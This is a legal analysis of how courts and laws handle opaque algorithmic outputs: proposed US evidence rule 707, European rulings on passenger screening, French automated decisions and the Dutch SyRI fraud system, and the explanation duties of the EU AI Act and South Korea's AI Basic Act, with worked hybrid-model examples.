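Federal judges screen expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but a party could try to avoid that screening by offering a program's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. According to the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert but would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The judge would have to find that the evidence met all four of Rule 702's requirements. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

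For a facial recognition result, the four requirements would raise questions like these:

| Requirement in Rule 702 | Question about the result |
|---|---|
| (a) It helps the judge or jury | Does the similarity help to show who was there? |
| (b) It rests on sufficient facts or data | Was the photograph clear enough? |
| (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods | How often does the program rank the wrong person first? |
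| (d) It reflects a reliable application to the case | Did the tests include pictures as dark and blurred as this one? |

None of the four requires an explanation of the output. A party could satisfy them with test results, much as the makers of IDx-DR did with the FDA, provided the tests resembled the case at hand.

The rule would also cover fewer cases than its title suggests, and it would not have applied to any of the prosecutions described here, even in federal court. Perlin testified as an expert about TrueAllele, so Rule 702 itself would have governed his evidence. Prosecutors did not plan to show Arteaga's or Miles's jury the facial recognition results. Courts consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply.

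The public comment period ran from August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The committee that drafted the rule held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Many critics objected to the rule's breadth. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that "machine-generated evidence" was so vague that, read literally, it covered a computer printout. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the foundation added that the text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. This argument has some merit, because a rule that sets conditions for evidence without an expert also confirms that a party can do without one. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), other critics considered the draft premature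 or expected it to cause a lot of side litigation.

The drafting committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. In early June its parent committee sent the proposal back for revision and further study, along with the separate problem of deepfakes, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The drafters scheduled a small conference with technical experts for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

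### Whether the other outputs matter

When nobody can explain an output, a judge can admit it with warnings and limit its weight, as in Loomis's case, or order disclosure, as in Pickett's. The judge can also exclude it, or admit it because scientists accept the method. The courts in these cases did not consider how many of the program's other outputs somebody could explain. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the COMPAS score in about 10 per cent of cases, but the court did not conclude that the other 90 per cent made the scores safe to follow, and it told judges to use their discretion for each defendant. In Miles's case, the disclosure required of prosecutors depended on what was relevant to his own defence.

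Wakefield's case is the hardest to fit this pattern, because the court let a program's general standing support a particular result. That standing came from scientists' acceptance of the method, not from a high rate of explained results. Courts can also reject individual results because of a program's general standing. Two computer scientists who addressed the court in Pickett's case pointed out that, within a single year, courts in New Jersey and Massachusetts had rejected over 30,000 breath-test results. Many of those readings were presumably correct.

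The share of explained outputs could still matter indirectly, and not in the way a developer would hope. Suppose a hybrid program for matching DNA gives readable reasons for 900 of 1,000 test samples and sends the 100 most difficult to an opaque model:

| Part of the program | Samples | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | 900 | 891 | 1% |
| Opaque model | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Whole program | 1,000 | 971 | 2.9% |

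A prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that the program is right 97 per cent of the time, even if the defendant's sample went to the opaque model, which is wrong one time in five. Rule 702's fourth requirement, reliable application to the case, gives a federal judge a reason to ask for the opaque model's error rate. New Jersey now requires disclosure for facial recognition. That disclosure would help a defence lawyer find the error rate if courts extended it to DNA programs and prosecutors had to reveal which part of the program produced the result.

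## European rulings that keep opaque systems out of some decisions

European courts have sometimes excluded a type of system from a task altogether, while American criminal courts have mostly responded to opaque software with warnings or disclosure. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that authorities may not screen air passengers with software that changes its own criteria. France's Constitutional Council had already barred officials from leaving decisions entirely to such software. A Dutch court had also struck down a law on fraud scoring, partly because nobody outside the government could check the model.

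### How passenger screening works

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send national authorities the booking record of everyone who flies between the EU and other countries. The record includes the passenger's itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Before each flight arrives or departs, a national passenger information unit screens the records for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

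The unit's software compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria officials set in advance. Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the European Commission describing these criteria as abstract profiles based on criminal investigations and intelligence. They are meant to find suspects the police don't yet know about.

An invented set of criteria shows how this could work:

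| Fact in the booking record | Points |
|---|---|
| Paid in cash | 3 |
| Booked the day before the flight | 2 |
| Chose an unusually roundabout route | 2 |
| Has often flown the same route | −3 |

If the software flagged anyone with at least five points, it would flag a passenger who paid in cash the day before the flight, but not a regular traveller who did the same, because she would have only two points. Criteria must take account of innocent circumstances like hers as well as suspicious ones. They must also target people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect, and must not put an ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage, even indirectly.

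### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

These requirements come from *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 21 June 2022. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the national law implementing the directive. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted many of its provisions narrowly.

One of them allows screening against "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194, the Court held that this word rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process "without human intervention or review", including the criteria and their weights. In the example, a self-learning system might raise the score for paying in cash from three points to five and then flag everyone who paid in cash, apart from regular travellers, although no official had chosen that rule.

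In paragraph 195, the Court added that if a program is so opaque that nobody can tell why it produced a match, the passenger may be unable to challenge the match effectively in court, for example as discriminatory. The Court also thought that such technology could make the required human review redundant. It took this reasoning from its Advocate General, an independent adviser. According to EDRi's summary of the Advocate General's opinion, human review is effective only if it is possible to understand why the algorithm produced the match.

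An officer who knows that the software flagged a passenger for paying in cash and taking a roundabout route can check both facts and look for an innocent explanation, such as a cancelled direct flight. If she knows only that an opaque model gave the passenger a high score, she has nothing specific to check, so she can either investigate from scratch or trust the score.

The ban in paragraph 194 covers models that change their criteria in use, so it does not cover a complex model that developers train once and then fix. A fixed model can still be opaque, and the concern about opacity in paragraph 195 applies to it just as much. A unit that used one would comply with the wording of the ban but might be unable to review the model's matches properly.

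Machine learning could still help officials design the criteria. Before the ruling, Thönnes (2021) noted that researchers and policy papers generally described the criteria as likely to come from self-learning algorithms. A unit could probably still search old records with such an algorithm, as long as officials understood the patterns it found and adopted them as fixed criteria.

### Five false matches in six

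The Court also relied on error figures from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020). In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the automated screening had wrongly identified at least five out of every six people it flagged (paragraph 106 of the ruling). This figure combines database matches with matches against criteria, so it doesn't show how often the criteria were wrong or how a self-learning system would perform.

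*Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports that German software produced 111,588 matches in 2019, and only 1,960 remained after police review. Similar names often caused false matches, and booking records often lacked a date of birth.

Even a very accurate program would mostly flag innocent people, because so few passengers are criminals. Suppose 100 of a million passengers are involved in serious crime. A program that found 90 of them and wrongly flagged just 0.05 per cent of everyone else would produce about 500 false matches. The share of its matches that were false would be

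$$\frac{500}{500+90}\approx 85\%.$$

The Court accepted that false matches limited the value of the screening, but did not accept that they made it unsuitable, because the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) called the decision to uphold the directive regrettable.

According to paragraph 124, whether the screening is suitable depends essentially on the human check that follows. A person must therefore review every match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The unit must give its reviewers objective criteria, keep records of their work, and drop a match if nothing in it supports a reasonable suspicion. The authority that receives a match may not rely on the automated result alone for a decision that seriously affects the passenger.

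A flagged passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't have to show her the criteria themselves at that stage. If she does go to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. The Court did not explicitly say that the authorities must tell people about a match, but *A Directive altered beyond recognition* argues that the Court seems to have introduced such a duty.

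### The French limit on fully automated decisions

France's Constitutional Council considered a wider range of decisions in June 2018, when it reviewed a law that let public bodies decide individual cases by algorithm alone. It upheld the law because of the conditions attached to it (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018, decision 2018-765 DC). The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and describe its main features if asked. If the authority can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not decide by that algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. If the person appeals to the authority, it may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

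Under paragraph 71, the authority must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person "en détail et sous une forme intelligible" (in detail and in an intelligible form) how it handled her case. The wording comes from *Amendement n° CL237*, by the bill's rapporteur, Forteza (2018). The Council concluded that a decision can't be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

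This explicit ban, like the one on passenger screening, covers only software that changes itself, but the duty to explain is broader. An authority with a fixed opaque model would control when the model changed but could not explain in detail how the model had processed a particular person's case. The Council did not rule on such a case, but the most natural reading is that the authority could not decide by that model alone. The authority could still use the model's score as one piece of evidence if an official made the decision.

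### SyRI and the secret decision tree

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The system could link 17 categories of data from different public bodies. It then produced a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them.

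The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree. It said that each warning sign added points, that less likely signs added more, and that the system flagged only people who reached a fixed threshold. One sign might be that two benefit claimants had registered at different addresses but lived together. The state refused to disclose the model or its actual list of signs because people could then adjust their behaviour, so The Hague District Court (2020) could not check whether the state had described the system correctly.

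The court accepted that the government had good reason to fight fraud, which the state put at €153 million in social security and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare. It also assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, which usually produces opaque models, although the law allowed it. The court still held that the law violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

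The law did not require the government to tell people that it had filed a risk report on them, and the court found it hard to see how they could defend themselves against one. No one outside the government could check whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The court took this risk seriously, and the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Government staff did check the results for errors, but the court considered this insufficient because how they made the final selection was also secret.

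Besides its secrecy, the law was defective because it allowed the government to link very large amounts of data without a full independent review beforehand. The court did not decide whether other legal safeguards could make up for a lack of insight into the model. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal.

### What happens to a hybrid

Suppose a passenger information unit uses a hybrid model that produces 600 matches, 480 from readable criteria and 120 from a fixed opaque model. The unit can explain 80 per cent of its matches, but this doesn't help the other 120 passengers, because the duty to review applies to each match. The unit would have to stop using the opaque model or find a way to give reviewers reasons they could check.

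The Court excluded self-learning systems even from passenger screening, a preliminary step where the software only flags people for an officer to look at. Calling the opaque model preliminary would therefore not solve the problem.

Limiting an opaque model to a preliminary role does help under the French decision. If an office has 1,000 benefit claims, readable rules could decide 800, and officials could decide the other 200 after seeing the opaque model's score. If the rules covered more claims, the office could automate more of its work, but the opaque model would gain no authority over the remaining claims. The officials would also have to consider those claims properly, as in California's rule for health insurers.

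If the state's description of SyRI was correct, the whole model was readable and every decision could be explained, but the law behind it still failed in court. Being able to explain only most of the decisions would not have been enough either.

The table shows how the rulings would probably apply to different parts of a hybrid. The entries on fixed opaque models are inferences, because none of the three courts ruled on one.

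| Part of the hybrid | EU passenger screening | French administrative decisions | Dutch fraud scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that the authority discloses | Allowed, with human review | May decide alone | Probably allowed, with limits on data |
| Fixed rules that the authority keeps secret | Allowed if a court can examine them | May only assist an official | Not allowed without other safeguards |
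| Fixed opaque model | Doubtful | Probably may only assist an official | Doubtful without other safeguards |
| Model that changes itself without human control | Barred | May only assist an official | Not decided |

The wording of paragraph 194 also rules out a gate that keeps retraining itself and changes which passengers it sends to the readable criteria and which to the opaque model. Even if the criteria and the model stayed fixed, the software would be changing the assessment process without human intervention.

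### How courts and agencies have applied the rulings

The passenger data case went back to Belgium, where the Constitutional Court's *Judgment 131/2023* (2023) annulled parts of the national law and upheld the rest on condition that the authorities follow the court's interpretation. Other countries have been slower. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025).

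The board wants authorities to give people enough information to question both the automated match and the human review. In a court case, the judge and the person concerned should be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision. The board accepts some exceptions but recommends clear rules for them. None of its recommendations deals with self-learning systems, so they don't settle whether a unit may use a fixed opaque model. Some police uses of AI must also meet the requirements of the EU AI Act.

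In France, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) concerns a dispute over access to the algorithms that universities use to assess applications. The Council upheld the disputed rule, subject to a reservation about its interpretation. The Council's 2018 decision remains a point of reference for the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), which included it among the precedents on algorithms in a file for a later case.

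### The cost in accuracy

The main objection to excluding opaque systems is that authorities may have to give up more accurate tools. In the earlier example, a model that cut false matches from 500 to 250 and still found all 90 criminals would spare 250 innocent people an officer's scrutiny. The Court wanted units to keep false matches to a minimum, but in paragraphs 194 and 195 it cited no evidence on whether self-learning systems make more or fewer mistakes than fixed criteria.

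Proving that a model is better is difficult. Reviewers can count false matches, but a unit rarely finds out which of the passengers it didn't flag were criminals. The unit could show that the new model produced 250 fewer false matches, but it would struggle to show that the model still found the same 90 people. Lenders have the same problem because they rarely learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

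Investigators' choices can also distort the results. If they look for fraud only in certain districts, they will find it only there. A model trained on those results could appear accurate while mostly reproducing their choice of districts.

Authorities can also reduce errors without an opaque model. More complete dates of birth would probably remove many of the false matches in Germany, and officials can turn some of the patterns that machine learning finds into readable criteria. Authorities lose the most by excluding opaque models when the useful patterns involve too many facts to write down as criteria. None of the three courts examined whether booking records or welfare files contain such patterns.

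## The EU AI Act: explaining the decision without explaining the model

The European rulings on passenger screening and fraud scoring each dealt with a single task, while the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a long list of them, including credit scoring, policing and welfare. The Act bans some uses of AI, but none of the bans depends on whether anyone can explain the model. For the sensitive uses on its list, providers may sell opaque models and deployers may use them, subject to duties such as testing, disclosure and human oversight. One article also gives the person affected a right to an explanation of the decision, but that explanation may reveal little about the model.

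Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a hybrid credit scorer to a bank (the deployer), which uses it on 10,000 mortgage applications a year. Readable rules score 8,000 of them, an opaque model scores the other 2,000, and loan officers make the final decisions. The scorer is a high-risk AI system because the Act's list of such systems includes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

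The supplier probably could not confine the high-risk label to the opaque part of the system. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* for comment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft calls for complex systems to be assessed as a whole and treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so putting a loan officer in charge would not stop the scorer from being high-risk. Assessing the whole system matters for applicants whom the rules refuse. If the bank's staff had written those rules by hand, the rules alone would probably not be an AI system, since the Act's definition requires software to infer how to produce its outputs.

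Four articles determine what people can learn about the scorer:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for the deployer to use properly, and supply instructions |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and tell people about it |
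| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person it affects |

### When the duties apply

All four articles were due to apply to the scorer from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) took effect and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the delay is 16 months for uses including credit assessment, hiring and policing.

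| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Does not apply |

The provisions that the Omnibus postponed include the one that makes a system high-risk. Article 86 belongs to a different chapter and was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, pointed this out while the Omnibus was still a proposal. Article 86 might already formally apply, but nobody would yet be subject to it. A mortgage applicant whom the bank refuses in December 2026 therefore can't use it.

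Some applicants will have to wait much longer for a right to an explanation. If the supplier puts its scorer on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Copies that the supplier sells later are also exempt if the design is unchanged. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so it appears to suspend Article 86 as well. In 2029, someone might have a right to an explanation from one bank but not from another that uses an older product. Moving the gate so that the opaque model scores 40 per cent of applicants instead of 20 would probably be a significant change, though no court has ruled on the point. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

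### What the supplier must tell the bank

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must ensure an "appropriate type and degree of transparency". Bank supervisors also treat explainability as a matter of degree.

Interpreting an output can require much less than explaining it. Suppose the opaque model gives an applicant a 7 per cent risk of default. If the supplier's tests show that about 7 in 100 people with that score default, a loan officer can interpret the figure correctly without knowing why this applicant received it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, part of the Act's preamble, goes further. It gives opacity and complexity as reasons for the duty and sets the expectation that the design will help deployers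 understand how the system works. But a recital explains a law without creating duties, so a supplier could argue that a well-tested probability is enough.

The supplier must also provide instructions for use. Among other things, these must include, "where applicable", a description of the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret that output. If the system lacks that ability, it seems the supplier can leave out the first item, since there is nothing to describe. Leaving out the second seems harder to justify, because the general duty to make outputs interpretable is not limited to "where applicable".

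In the instructions, the supplier must also disclose the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it, and these disclosures matter more for a hybrid model. As with the DNA program, the opaque model's error rate could be much higher than the overall rate. Which part of the system scored the applicant is therefore a known circumstance that may affect accuracy, and a supplier that disclosed only the overall rate would be omitting it.

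The instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". Checking whether one ethnic group gets more of the opaque scores requires knowing applicants' ethnic origin, which EU law treats as sensitive data. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases, subject to conditions such as deleting the data afterwards. The biases must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Giving one group more opaque scores might qualify if it left that group less able to contest refusals, but the Act doesn't mention this kind of gap, and Article 4a doesn't oblige a bank to look for it.

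### Human oversight

*Article 14*, in the same European Commission text, concerns the people who oversee a system. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to stop the system safely and to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation".

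The overseer must have these powers, but the article does not generally require her to use them on every output. A bank could comply while its officers looked closely at only some of the scores.

The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can drop this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. When police search recorded footage for a person, they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the match. Confirmation is a fairly good substitute for explanation here, since an officer can compare two photographs without knowing why the program matched them. It would work less well for credit scoring, because a loan officer can't confirm an applicant's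 predicted risk of default by looking at her.

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must follow the supplier's instructions and choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system. It must make sure the scorer's input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

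Unlike most deployers, a bank fulfils its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial services law already imposes on it, so its ordinary supervisors may largely determine how closely it watches the opaque model. It must also keep the scorer's logs with its other regulatory records. Deployers in other sectors must keep logs for at least six months. If they then delete them, they may be able to explain little to someone who asks later.

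Finally, the bank must tell all 10,000 applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system, even if the system only assists its staff. Article 26 does not require the bank to tell them which part of the scorer produced their scores, so an applicant may not know that hers came from the part nobody can explain.

### What the loan officer should do with an opaque score

Suppose the bank normally refuses a mortgage if the estimated risk is above 4 per cent, and the opaque model estimates an applicant's risk at 7 per cent. The Act lets the loan officer disregard the score but does not specify when she should.

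The officer can check the model's data even though she can't check its reasons. If the file shows that the applicant repaid a debt that the scorer counted as outstanding, she can correct the error and run the scorer again. She can see from the instructions whether the supplier tested the model on similar people, such as the self-employed. She can also assess the applicant's income, debts and deposit without using the score, ideally before she sees it.

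If that assessment supports a refusal, the officer can give her own reasons. The decision is harder when she would have approved the loan. None of the four articles forbids her to refuse because of the score alone, and a well-tested model's score may reflect a risk she missed. But she would be relying on an output she has no way to question in this case. A more careful policy would be to treat the score as grounds for further inquiry, such as asking for more bank statements, and to refuse only if she finds a reason she can state.

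Overriding the score also gives the bank information it would not otherwise get. If officers approve 300 applicants whose risk of default the model put at 7 per cent, about 21 should default. If only 6 do, either the model overestimates the risk or the officers are good at picking out the safer applicants. Either way, the bank has reason to let its officers keep overriding the model. But mortgage defaults can take years to appear.

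Coverage determines the workload for this kind of review. At an hour for each application, 2,000 opaque scores would take 2,000 hours a year, somewhat more than one full-time job. If the rules scored 90 per cent of applicants instead of 80, the officers could finish in half the time or spend twice as long on each case.

The Act sets no minimum share of outputs that must be explainable. A supplier that can explain 80 per cent of its system's outputs could cite that figure as evidence of an "appropriate" degree of transparency under Article 13, and an authority might give it some weight. The figure would have less effect under Article 14, under which the overseer must be able to disregard the output in any particular situation, including the 20 per cent of cases the supplier cannot explain. It would have no effect under Article 86, which gives each affected person a right to an explanation.

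### The right in Article 86

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives an affected person the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. Each part of the article defines or limits that right.

The deployer must have taken its decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. This is broader than the GDPR's "based solely on automated processing" and can cover a decision by a loan officer who also considers other things. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171* is narrower, covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. A court could use the recital to interpret the article, but not to add a condition that the article lacks.

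The difference would matter to an applicant whose loan officer gave the score some weight but not the most. The bank's records could help settle such a dispute. If the opaque model recommended 1,500 refusals and the officers followed 1,470 of them, the bank would struggle to argue that the scores played a minor part. Its argument would be much stronger if the officers had approved 600 of those applications.

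The decision must also have "legal effects" or affect the person in a similarly significant way. AlgoSoc expects courts to interpret these words as they do in the GDPR, and refusing someone a mortgage would very probably qualify. The person must also consider that the effect harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this requirement depends on her own view, she presumably doesn't have to prove the harm before she gets the explanation.

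The deployer must first explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The bank would have to tell the applicant that the software estimated her risk of default, that an officer saw the estimate, and how much the officer's decision depended on it. For a hybrid, the bank should probably add, to be accurate, that no readable rule covered her case and that an opaque model scored it. Otherwise, she might read a general description of the scorer and assume that a rule had decided her case.

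The deployer must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision is the bank's refusal, not the score it relied on. The bank can leave out minor considerations because it only has to explain the "main" elements. The central dispute about Article 86 is whether the reasons behind the score can be main elements of the refusal.

### Who is left out

Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and it excludes one of those, the safety of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply and road traffic. EU or national law can create further exceptions. AI in medical devices usually counts as high-risk under Annex I instead, so a patient in Europe whose eye scan is analysed by software like IDx-DR would generally have no right to an explanation under this article, although the GDPR might give her one.

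Article 6(3) also exempts some systems for listed uses from the high-risk category. A system qualifies if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. AlgoSoc warns that companies could use these exceptions to classify their own systems out of the Act. But providers must document why they think an exception applies, and authorities can ask for the document, overrule the provider and fine it if it was avoiding the rules. The exceptions also don't apply to systems that profile people, such as mortgage scorers.

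The last limit is in paragraph 3. Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. For a bank, it often does:

| Refusal | Main source of a right to an explanation |
|---|---|
| Consumer loan, decided by software alone | GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive |
| Consumer loan, decided by an officer who considered the score | Consumer Credit Directive |
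| Mortgage, decided by software alone | GDPR |
| Mortgage, decided by an officer who considered the score | Article 86 |

The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover mortgages. The EU's mortgage directive requires a lender to tell a refused applicant if it based the decision on automated processing, but not to explain the decision. Article 86 could therefore matter to the applicants in the example.

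Even then, Article 86 covers only cases in which the officer gives the score real weight without letting it determine the result. If officers almost always follow the scores, the Court of Justice's credit-scoring rulings bring the case under the GDPR, which applies instead of Article 86. If an officer decides from the file and barely looks at the score, she may not have decided "on the basis of" it, in which case neither right applies. As with the GDPR, a more thorough human review can remove the applicant's legal right to an explanation, although the officer will then have better reasons to give if the bank chooses to share them.

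Article 86 may be more useful outside lending. AlgoSoc suggests that it could help with partly automated decisions about public benefits, and with worker-management software that falls outside the GDPR because it doesn't use personal data. The Commission's original proposal for the Act contained no right to an explanation, so people would have had to rely on other laws, for instance by asking a national court for the technical documentation and logs. Under Article 86, they can ask the deployer for an explanation without starting a case.

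### Two readings of "the main elements of the decision"

On a narrow reading of Article 86, the bank has to explain its own decision but not the score behind it. It could write to the applicant that software estimated her risk of default at 7 per cent, that the bank's usual limit is 4 per cent, and that the officer found nothing in her file to justify an exception. The bank could write this without knowing why the model gave her that score, so the fifth of its scores that it cannot explain would cause it no legal difficulty under the article.

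BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues for a broader reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants the explanation to cover the purpose of the system, the specific data used, and how the deployer used them and reached the particular outcome. The person should learn enough to recognise a breach of her rights and decide whether to complain or go to court.

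| Statement in the bank's letter | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Software scored your application and a loan officer decided | Required | Required |
| Your estimated risk was 7 per cent and our limit is 4 per cent | Required | Required |
| The software used these facts about you | Probably not required | Required |
| These facts raised your estimated risk the most | Not required | Required |
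| The officer reviewed your file and had the authority to overrule the software | Possibly required, as part of the system's role | Required |

The wording of Article 86 favours the narrow reading. It refers to elements of the decision, while the GDPR refers to the "logic involved" in automated processing. If the legislators had wanted the deployer to explain the model's reasoning, they could have reused the GDPR's phrase. The narrow reading also fits better with Article 13, which requires a supplier to pass on information for explaining outputs only "where applicable". It would be odd if the bank then owed every applicant information that the supplier did not have to provide.

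The purpose of the right favours the broad reading because, according to Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC points out that in Dun & Bradstreet the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right by asking what people needed it for, and that both laws use the word "meaningful". It also quotes the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued in 2019 that a person's other rights determine how much transparency they need. For example, people have to be able to see errors to exercise a right to correct them, and have to see which factors counted to exercise a right against discrimination.

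Under the narrow reading, applicants would also learn least in the cases where the software mattered most. If an officer has thought hard about an application, the main elements of the decision are her reasons, and the letter can give them, but if she has mostly followed the score, the only main element is that the score was too high. American credit law does not let a lender give a failed score as its reason, and a European court might well doubt that a letter giving only that reason is "meaningful".

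The courts could settle on a position between the two. Article 86 does not require the bank to trace the model's calculation or use an interpretable model, so the narrow reading seems right about that. But the bank could list the data it used and state which changes would have brought the estimate below 4 per cent, as the Court of Justice suggested for the GDPR. That would meet much of BEUC's demand, although such statements can be selective.

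BEUC's other proposals go further than the Act. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they think no explanation is due. Article 86 gives people only a right to "obtain" explanations and sets no deadline. BEUC also wants people to be able to use the explanation in a complaint to the authority that supervises AI systems, for example if it reveals that nobody was overseeing the scoring system. Article 85 already allows such complaints, but an applicant who knows only her score would struggle to write one.

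### Guidance, standards and the courts

No EU guidance settles the dispute. The Commission's list of planned guidelines, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes the requirements for high-risk systems, deployers' obligations and the overlap with data protection law, but has no entry for Article 86. The Act, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 13, 14 and 26 but does not list Article 86. The Commission's joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board on the overlap with data protection law could still cover when the GDPR's right replaces the one in Article 86.

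Technical standards will probably help suppliers more than applicants. The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for the high-risk requirements, and delays in that work were one reason for the Omnibus. The Commission stresses in its Q&A slides that the standards are voluntary, so a supplier can comply with Articles 13 and 14 in some other way. Even a detailed transparency standard would not bind the bank or a court on what a refused applicant should be told.

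Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) has published two advisory manuals, neither of which binds a court. Its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, which is close to BEUC's view. Its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) describes what an explanation should contain and includes a template letter for requesting one.

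In 2024 a Bulgarian court referred questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice in case C-806/24, a dispute over charges that a phone company had calculated automatically. The case is poorly suited to deciding what the article means, because phone billing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the dispute arose before any system counted as high-risk.

### South Korea's feasibility limit

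South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, deals with the opaque fifth more directly. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. Article 34 requires businesses to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it, and an overview of the training data. In the English translation, this duty applies only as far as technically feasible. Article 3, on general principles, similarly provides for affected people to receive an explanation of the main criteria and principles within technical and reasonable limits.

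The Korean duty therefore requires more than the narrow reading of Article 86, because the main criteria behind an AI's result concern the model as well as the bank's decision. But the duty is weaker where the model is hard to explain. A Korean bank with the same hybrid scorer could give full criteria for the 8,000 applications that the rules scored and argue that doing so was not feasible for the other 2,000.

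How far that argument goes depends on what "feasible" means. If it means feasible for the model the bank chose, a bank can reduce its duty by choosing a more opaque model. If it means feasible with the technology available, an authority could ask why the bank didn't use a readable scorecard, or why it didn't at least test how changes in an applicant's data would have affected her score.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not limit the right to an explanation to cases where one is technically feasible. The phrase "when technically feasible" appears in Article 14, where it applies to oversight measures that the provider builds into the system. A European bank therefore can't tell an applicant who has a right to an explanation that its model is too complex to explain. On the narrow reading, the bank seldom needs to make that argument, because it can explain its decision without explaining the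 score.

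## Frontier models: oversight when most behaviour cannot be explained

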